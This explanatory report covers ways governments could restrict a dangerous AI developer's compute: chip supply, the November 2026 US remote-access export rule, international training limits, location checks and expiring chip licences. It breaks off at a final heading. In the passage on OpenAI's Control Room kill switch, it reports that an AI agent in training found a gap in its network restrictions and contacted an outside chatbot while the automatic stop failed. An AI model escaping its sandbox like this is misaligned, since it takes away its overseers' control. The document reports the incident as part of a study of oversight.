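# Restricting a dangerous AI developer's compute: continuing controls, one-off interventions and control of the chip supply chain

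## What compute does an AI developer depend on, and what can restricting it achieve?

Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to build and run their models. Most of it comes from specialised processors called AI chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Every leading AI model has needed a great deal of compute, so governments have begun to use it to influence who can build what. The United States, for example, restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China. A government could go further and restrict the compute of a single developer whose work it judges likely to cause catastrophic harm. It could limit that developer's access year after year, disable or destroy its chips in a single operation, or control the supply of new ones.

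### What the chips are for

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, does very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Developers link thousands of these chips to work on a single job.

AI developers use chips to train models. The chips run huge amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training produces a file of these weights. Before a big training run, developers experiment with smaller runs to find out which methods work, test how results change with scale, and generate artificial training data. They also use chips for inference, which means running a finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to do work for the developer itself.

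The large training runs that policy debates tend to focus on account for a small share of a developer's spending on compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The estimate covers one company in one year, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) mentions a similar pattern at other developers. It also attributes roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to research and training, and half to inference for around a billion users.

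A developer needs compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. Without experiments, it would be guessing at what to train, and a wrong guess can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Without inference, it can't earn revenue from its models or use them in its own research. A rule that caught only final training runs would have left about nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 research spending untouched. A cut to all compute is harder to dodge, but the developer still chooses which uses to reduce. A company that split its chips evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could in principle lose half of them and keep its research going at full strength by dropping its customers. A state-backed company might be able to afford that, but a private one probably couldn't for long.

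### How much compute there is, and who holds it

Chips differ in speed, so analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

By this measure, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The installed stock (chips in working order) was smaller because new chips take weeks or months to install. About 16 million were running if the lag is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

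The flow of new chips, measured by the computing capacity added each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it doubles about every nine months. The rate in 2023 was roughly sixfold. Total capacity has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives growth of 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026.

If the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, about three-fifths of it is new by the end of that year. Chips last for several years, so a developer that received no new ones during that year would keep nearly all its compute, but its share of the world total would fall by about 60%.

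Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also calculates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

Owning chips and using them are different things, though. These are Epoch AI's estimates of what the five biggest known users among AI developers had at the end of 2025, all of them American or part of American companies:

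| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, some rented |
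| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

Together that is about 6 million, well under half of what was probably running. The rest goes to smaller developers, systems that choose adverts and social media posts, and many other uses.

If a developer owns its data centre, a government that wants to turn off the chips has to act against the developer or the site itself. If the developer rents, the government can instead give the order to the cloud company, which has many other customers and may not want to fight it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so such an order would take away capacity that the company had counted on for years. Renting also means that knowing who owns a data centre isn't enough to know whose models run there. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus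 1, a site in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

Renting also gives a developer remote access to chips in countries that would not export them to it. Epoch AI describes this access as generally lawful for Chinese customers under current US export controls, subject to checks on who the customer is and what the chips are for.

### Why governments can get a grip on compute

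Unlike data and algorithms, chips are hard to copy. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) builds on this difference, arguing that compute is governable because companies can't easily hide it, governments can withhold it, its quantity can be measured, and few firms make the chips.

AI data centres can be detected because they are so large. By late 2025 they drew about 29.6 gigawatts worldwide, as much as New York State at its peak, according to Stanford figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Outsiders can also estimate the size of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

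Chips are excludable because they are physical goods that a seller can decline to ship. After the US tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, Nvidia's official exports to China paused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper specifications. A government can therefore shut a country out of one company's chips, but the country may turn to another company's.

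The H100-equivalent is one way to quantify compute. US export rules use a related score, total processing performance, on which an H100 gets about 16,000. Any such unit leaves something out. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an Epoch AI comparison of all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, while capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in theory. A limit that counted only raw operations would have missed much of that growth.

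One firm, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

All four properties are strongest at large scale, but even there they are weaker when a state, such as China, does not want to disclose its figures. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, but this leaves out smuggled chips and chips abroad. Epoch AI puts the smuggled chips alone at between 290,000 and 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a count of about 2.7 million that includes smuggling and rented Western capacity, and separately estimates 2.8 million from the work China's AI industry does. The two figures agree closely, but the second assumes that a fifth of China's chips are busy at any moment. ChinaTalk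 considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

Compute controls can miss small projects entirely. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins better than any human could and took less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. They conclude that compute controls suit risks from a few models that need very large amounts of compute, and add that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling.

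### Three ways to restrict it

A continuing control is a limit that works only while someone keeps enforcing it. Export controls are a familiar example. They require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. A government could also forbid cloud companies to serve a named developer. A ban on chip sales slows a developer's growth but leaves its existing chips running, while a ban on rental can remove compute it already uses. Officials have to keep checking compliance with either ban because the developer has an incentive to keep trying to evade it.

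A one-off intervention is a single act that disables, seizes or destroys compute. Examples range from a court-ordered seizure to a military attack. It immediately reduces the developer's installed compute but doesn't restrict new supply, so the developer can start replacing what it lost straight away if anyone will sell or rent compute to it.

Supply-chain control means controlling who can obtain new chips, or the machines, memory and services that chipmakers need. It works even on developers nobody has identified yet, since they too must get their chips from somewhere, but it does not remove chips already in circulation. It overlaps with continuing controls. A US rule on chip exports, for instance, is a continuing control that works through the supply chain.

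### What to ask of each one

Five tests make the options comparable.

- Time bought is how much later the developer reaches a dangerous capability. A useful first step is the compute lag: how many months the developer's installed compute is behind where it would otherwise have been. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so losing half of it would have put the company back about six months. A lag in capability may be shorter, because better methods can make up for missing chips.
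- The cost of keeping it up covers inspectors, lawyers, intelligence work, lost sales and the patience of allies, for as long as the restriction lasts.
- Ease of evasion is how much compute the developer can win back by smuggling, renting abroad, hiding or changing supplier, and how soon.
- Reversibility matters because the government may be wrong, or the developer may change its ways. An official can grant a licence tomorrow. Nobody can un-bomb a data centre.
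- Harm to others includes other tenants of the same data centre, people who rely on the developer's products, and anyone caught up in retaliation. It also includes political damage. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive controls on compute could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments.

### Three kinds of developer

The answers depend heavily on whom the government is dealing with.

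A developer is easiest to restrict when it is subject to the restricting government's own law, as all five developers in the table are in the United States. The government can demand records, send inspectors and give orders to both the company and its cloud suppliers. The company can challenge those orders in court, which slows enforcement but protects against the government's mistakes.

A government has much less control over a developer that a rival state protects. The United States cannot order a Chinese developer to switch off chips in China. It can try to restrict sales of chips, chipmaking machines and cloud services by American and allied firms, and its other options are diplomacy and force. The Chinese government may retaliate, pay for substitutes or help the developer evade the restrictions.

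Most of the tools above don't apply to a hidden group that no government has identified or found, because governments need a name to issue an order and a location to carry out a strike. Measures that cover everyone might still catch it. Heim and colleagues discuss "know your customer" checks, like those banks make, on direct purchasers of large amounts of cloud compute. A hidden group would struggle to gather tens of thousands of advanced chips unnoticed. It could more easily gather a few hundred, which could be enough to run a model that somebody else had trained.

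### Who decides that a developer is dangerous

In practice, whichever government can restrict the compute makes the decision, and it may get it wrong. Heim and colleagues think it reasonable to act before any harm occurs when the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They want safeguards around such powers, including judicial review, independent inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reporting. They also raise the more speculative idea that several parties could share control over the riskiest training runs, so that none could start one alone. Judicial review works best for a domestic company, because no court has the power to settle a dispute between two rival states over whether one of them is harbouring a dangerous developer.

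It is also hard to get evidence that a developer is dangerous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists things that outsiders can check now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and whether the developer followed its promised safety tests. Techniques for looking inside a model are not yet good enough to prove to another party what the model would do. A government is therefore likely to know much more about the size of a training run than about the danger of the resulting model. Lawmakers have used size as a stand-in for danger. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties at 10^25. Regulators can use such thresholds to decide where to look first, but they are weak grounds for seizing a company's chips, let alone destroying them. A government would also want audits, test results or testimony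 from insiders. Against a rival state's developer, it would probably have to rely on intelligence, which outsiders can seldom check.

Even if a government correctly judges a developer to be dangerous and succeeds in restricting its compute, it only delays the developer's next, more capable model. A developer that loses most of its chips still has the weights of its existing models, and can run them on whatever chips it has left or can rent. Safety researchers could use the delay to find better ways of controlling a more capable model, and diplomats could use it to negotiate limits on building one.

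## How do continuing legal limits on chips and cloud access work?

A government has the most legal power at home and less over chips its companies have sold abroad. To restrict a foreign developer that uses foreign chips, it needs other governments to agree.

### Powers over a developer at home

The strictest domestic control would require developers to get a licence before starting a training run above a certain size. Officials could refuse the licence, attach conditions or withdraw it later. Such licences are still only proposals. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, summarise one called *A Narrow Path*, which combines licensing above compute thresholds with a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to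 be able to halt AI development.

The thresholds that lawmakers have adopted do much less. President Biden's 2023 order only required companies to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, which is still in force, a developer whose model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations must assess and reduce the model's risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. That power applies only to the product, so the developer could leave the EU market and continue training its next model in Texas.

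China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also apply only to models offered to the public in China. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could sway public opinion. The Chinese government probably has less need for a specific statute, since it has many informal ways to pressure a company.

None of these instruments limits how many chips a developer may use. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, orders to cloud companies might work better. Biden's order also called for cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, so that officials could see when foreigners used American data centres to train models (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finalised them when Biden left office. Identity checks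 alone would not restrict a particular developer. The government would also have to require providers to refuse it, and the providers would have to recognise it even when it used a reseller or shell company.

The United States can already impose that duty in an emergency when the developer is foreign. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block American companies' dealings with named foreign persons. The Act is poorly suited to a purely American developer, so the government would have to find another statute or ask Congress to pass one.

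An order to build an off switch could also meet resistance in court. Bernabei and colleagues cite a 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple to help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the hearing, so the court never decided whether the government could force Apple to help. A developer ordered to build an off switch could raise much the same objection. On the other hand, the big American developers have promised the White House that they will voluntarily report certain risks, and OpenAI's chief executive has asked the Senate for an international agency to verify compute use.

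### What a cooperating developer can switch off

OpenAI has since built an off switch for its own purposes. Control Room, which it announced on 9 November 2026, can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as an experiment or a test, and the job's code obtains an ID from Control Room.
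2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To halt the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with that ID, and the engines refuse every later request from it.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests. OpenAI put the switch in the engines because researchers constantly rewrite the code of their jobs, while the engines are few and similar.

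A stopped job may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring program has decided to stop the job, and that decision can take far longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A run could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone meets these targets. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers.

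In September 2026 the targets didn't help much. An AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and there was confusion about whether to end the run. Somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

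A government could order a company with Control Room to halt its research jobs, and the company could comply in under a minute without unplugging any chips. It could restart the jobs just as easily if the order turned out to be a mistake. Control Room can stop reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because this training needs a constant supply of model output. Pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text, doesn't generate output, so the company would presumably have to stop it some other way.

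The larger limitation is that OpenAI controls the switch. In August 2026 it chose to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold after that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such pauses as part of how the company paces development, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use or public release. But a developer that wanted to defy an order could bypass its own software. Officials would then need either the cloud company to cut off the machines or inspectors in the building.

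### Chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Export controls make the sale of a chip conditional on what happens to it afterwards, because the government can't simply give its owner orders once the chip has left the country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but until November 2026 those companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips and built data centres to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

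The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, set out to close this route with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. The rule also tightens the checks on factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

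Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

An exporter must find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including checks on who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information and the exporter ships anyway, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

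The threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would reach the threshold, as would four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips.

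That's very small by the standards of the leading developers. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, is about 400 times as large. But 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, would perform 4×10^24 operations in about five months. That is roughly what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones in early 2025. So the threshold prevents a Chinese company from renting a frontier cluster at a foreign site but leaves it enough compute for serious research.

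BIS adds together the compute that restricted companies get from "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share work and data as a single system. This stops an operator from dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper. Unlinked sites count separately, so a developer could apparently still rent several hundred H100s from each of several unconnected operators. The developer would struggle to use them for one big training run, but could use them for separate experiments or for serving customers, which account for most of developers' spending on compute.

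The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States, because it applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. National Law Review concludes that the text doesn't cover renting from American data centres. American officials can at least inspect those data centres and give orders to their owners, if a law lets them.

BIS also added a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will reach forbidden users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Companies with American headquarters can take chips to the five countries without a licence as long as the exporter files monthly reports, but they are not exempt from the remote-access control. An American cloud company could therefore fill a data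 centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to rent more than the threshold amount there to a Chinese developer.

The rule also covers existing rental arrangements. A data centre that was providing "significant" compute to restricted companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS does not define "significant" here or say which prohibition the licence would lift. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as a shopping site's suggestions, but Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to require a licence for those too after 90 days.

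A licence requirement can still allow a transaction. BIS will review remote-access applications case by case, but its default for most direct sales of advanced chips to China is refusal. It makes a conditional exception for some weaker chips. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, shipments of such a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

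These controls restrict developers by country, not by how dangerous they are, so a careful laboratory in Shanghai faces rental limits that a reckless one in Toronto doesn't. To single out one foreign developer, officials could put it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with listed goods. But if the developer only rents chips, the effect of listing it again depends on whether renting counts as supplying.

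### The dispute over authority

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing time receives none of these. According to earlier guidance quoted by WilmerHale, BIS used to treat the service of providing computing capacity as outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to cloud access, which suggests that its officials thought they needed new legislation. Congress had not passed the bill by 18 November 2026.

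BIS tries to get round the problem by regulating what people use the chips for. If a data centre abroad starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, the agency treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within that country, which requires a licence. This is fairly ordinary for new shipments, since the United States has long restricted exports for particular uses. It's harder to justify when a Malaysian company already owns the chips and only the customer using them changes, so a legal challenge looks more likely to succeed there.

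BIS also says that some of the renting was illegal all along. A 2023 rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The agency now interprets this to include chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or uses more than half of the data centre's compute. It has invited violators to come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. They are hard to reconcile with its old guidance, which cloud companies could reasonably have relied on when they signed their contracts.

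If a court struck down only the part of the rule about chips already abroad, the control on new shipments would soon cover most foreign capacity, because most of the world's compute is less than a year old. A ruling against the whole remote-access control would reopen the rental market until Congress acted.

### International limits on training

American law can't do much about a developer that uses Chinese chips in China. A limit there would need China's consent, which China would be very unlikely to give without similar limits on American companies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement on this basis. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades.

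The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips and would check whether the chips were being used to run existing models or train new ones.

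A rough calculation shows that the limit on chips and the limits on training fit together. It assumes that each group of chips works on a single training run at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the training times.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored group under MIRI's draft | 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
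| Remote-access threshold in the US rule | 750 | 9 hours | 39 days | 13 months |
| Colossus 1 | 300,000 | 1.4 minutes | 2.3 hours | 23 hours |

A group with 16 chips could therefore break the rule on approval within three weeks, quite possibly without being detected. To break the outright ban, it would have to train for years or assemble more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. But an operator of a site the size of Colossus 1 could pass the limit within hours of shutting out the inspectors, which is why the draft requires continuing access, not just an annual visit.

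DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took four to five times as much compute to train as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues argue for such a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model every year. Its supporters accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead, and that it would risk leaks of sensitive information and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

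They think the halt has to be international because a narrower one wouldn't last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Barnett and colleagues see no remaining technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They think concentrating compute in a few registered data centres needs significant work, and that chips that report their own location and software that monitors what chips are doing are a long way off.

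The "Compute Pause Button" relies more on those unfinished tools. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* as a system that would block training above a compute threshold anywhere in the world. It would combine limits built into the chips, a registry that tracks chips and their users from factory to data centre, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. The paper compares its operation to a tax system. Governments write the rules, enforce some of them in advance by licensing buyers (much as employers deduct tax from wages), and audit afterwards to catch violators the earlier checks missed.

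Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the parts to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. If they're right, a pause couldn't start until manufacturers had redesigned their chips and owners had replaced or modified millions of old ones. MIRI's draft suggests using inspectors until the chips can do the job. That would be intrusive and expensive, and rivals would worry about spying, but the pause could begin sooner.

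The Pause Button proposes a clearer procedure for updating its threshold. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the limit, and could lower it when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. The panel would use test results to help set the limit, but not to decide whether an individual model was safe, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. The EU already has a version of this procedure, which lets the Commission change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

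Negotiation could take longer than the technology allows. Bernabei and colleagues compare it to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first American proposals for international control of nuclear material came in 1946, but serious talks began only after a speech seven years later, and negotiating the agency's statute and bringing it into force took another four years. No government backs MIRI's draft yet, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

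Even a working agreement would leave the chips intact. If a country withdrew and sent the inspectors home, it could start a prohibited training run the same day. The other members would know where its declared data centres were, but they would have very little time to persuade it to stop.

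## Can the chips enforce the limits themselves?

Chips cannot yet enforce the limits themselves. Nvidia's newest chips can help show where they are, but nobody has built an AI chip that shuts down when a government withdraws permission to use it. Engineers have published designs for one. If such chips were in use and a country expelled inspectors, the chips in its data centres would lose permission to run within days or weeks.

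### Checking where a chip is

The simplest proposals only establish a chip's location. GPS is a poor way to do it, because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and a smuggler can fake them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an alternative that measures signal delay:

1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip.
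2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering.
3. The server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.
4. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a landmark in Singapore that sends it a query must wait at least 17 milliseconds for the reply to come back. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who extracted it could have a computer in Singapore answer on behalf of the chip in Shenzhen.

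*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a software-only version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s.

The method is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents would pass every check.

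Delay checks also don't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, since a chip that isn't running can't reply. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks as a first alarm and following up with a video tour or an inspector when something looks wrong. A video tour is cheaper than sending an inspector, but a smuggler could stage it or generate it with AI.

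### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers a free monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the server reports the chips' temperature, power use and faults. Nvidia has published the program's code and says it can't change anything on the server. Once a day, the chip signs a record of its firmware and settings, and an Nvidia service checks the record against the expected values. This check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The tool estimates the chips' location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

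When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this might limit its value against smugglers, who presumably wouldn't use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The operators could then use it to show American auditors where their chips are. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chips and no penalty for refusing. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Even if each has the computing power of several H100s, that's a small part of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025.

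Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025. An industry association to which Nvidia belongs opposed the bill in March 2026 as untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors in the House, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply but never put it in writing (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). On 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

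In June, Huizenga (2026) set out a House version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying whether an exported AI chip has gone somewhere forbidden. Signal-delay checks, regular on-site audits or sworn statements from a trusted American operator would all count. The department could add stronger mechanisms after a review due within two years. But the amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches, "geofencing" that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to chips for tracking. It also exempts chips inside the United States.

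A law like this would help officials find smuggled chips but wouldn't let them turn the chips off. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting.

### Licences that run out

An owner can block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Licensing schemes avoid this problem by making the chip stop unless it keeps getting permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the steps:

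1. The chip generates a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a private key and sends back the result, which is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

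A licence fits only one random number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence or copy one from another chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a gentler proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, which would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand chips with expired licences would then do the work of a hundred licensed ones. The commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already own.

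If a licence lasts 90 days, chips diverted to a developer will work for at most 90 more days, and for 45 days on average if the date of the diversion is random. This assumes that the authority finds out about the diversion before it next renews the licence. The authority could require a location check for renewal, which would catch a chip that had moved to another country but not one that a forbidden customer was renting.

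A shorter licence leaves less time for misuse but makes honest users more dependent on the renewal service. The table assumes 750 diverted H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. It also assumes that honest users' licences expire on different days, that these users renew on the last day, and that the renewal service fails for three days.

| Licence period | Longest unauthorised use | Training operations in that time | Renewals per chip per year | Honest chips stopped by the end of the outage |
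|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 2.3×10^24 | 4 | 3% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 7.7×10^23 | 12 | 10% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 1.8×10^23 | 52 | 43% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 2.6×10^22 | 365 | 100% |

With 90-day licences, the diverted chips could do more than twice the training that MIRI's draft agreement would allow anyone. With one-day licences, they could do only about a fortieth of the limit, but an outage would shut down every honest user by the second day. Even losing 10% of the chips could be serious, because a large training run needs its chips to stay synchronised and may halt if some drop out. Owners could protect themselves by renewing halfway through each licence, which would double the number of renewals. The authority would then have to watch for owners hoarding licences, since licences add up in Petrie's design.

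Petrie suggests a period of days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. This would be harder for data centres that stay off the internet for security, because their staff would have to take the random numbers out and bring the licences in, and might worry that other data was leaving with the numbers.

In Petrie's design the allowance also drops to zero whenever the chip loses power. A chip that was unplugged and smuggled abroad wouldn't work on arrival, so the periods in the table apply only to chips that stay plugged in while their user changes. But an honest operator would also need new licences after every power cut.

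### Building the switch into the circuit

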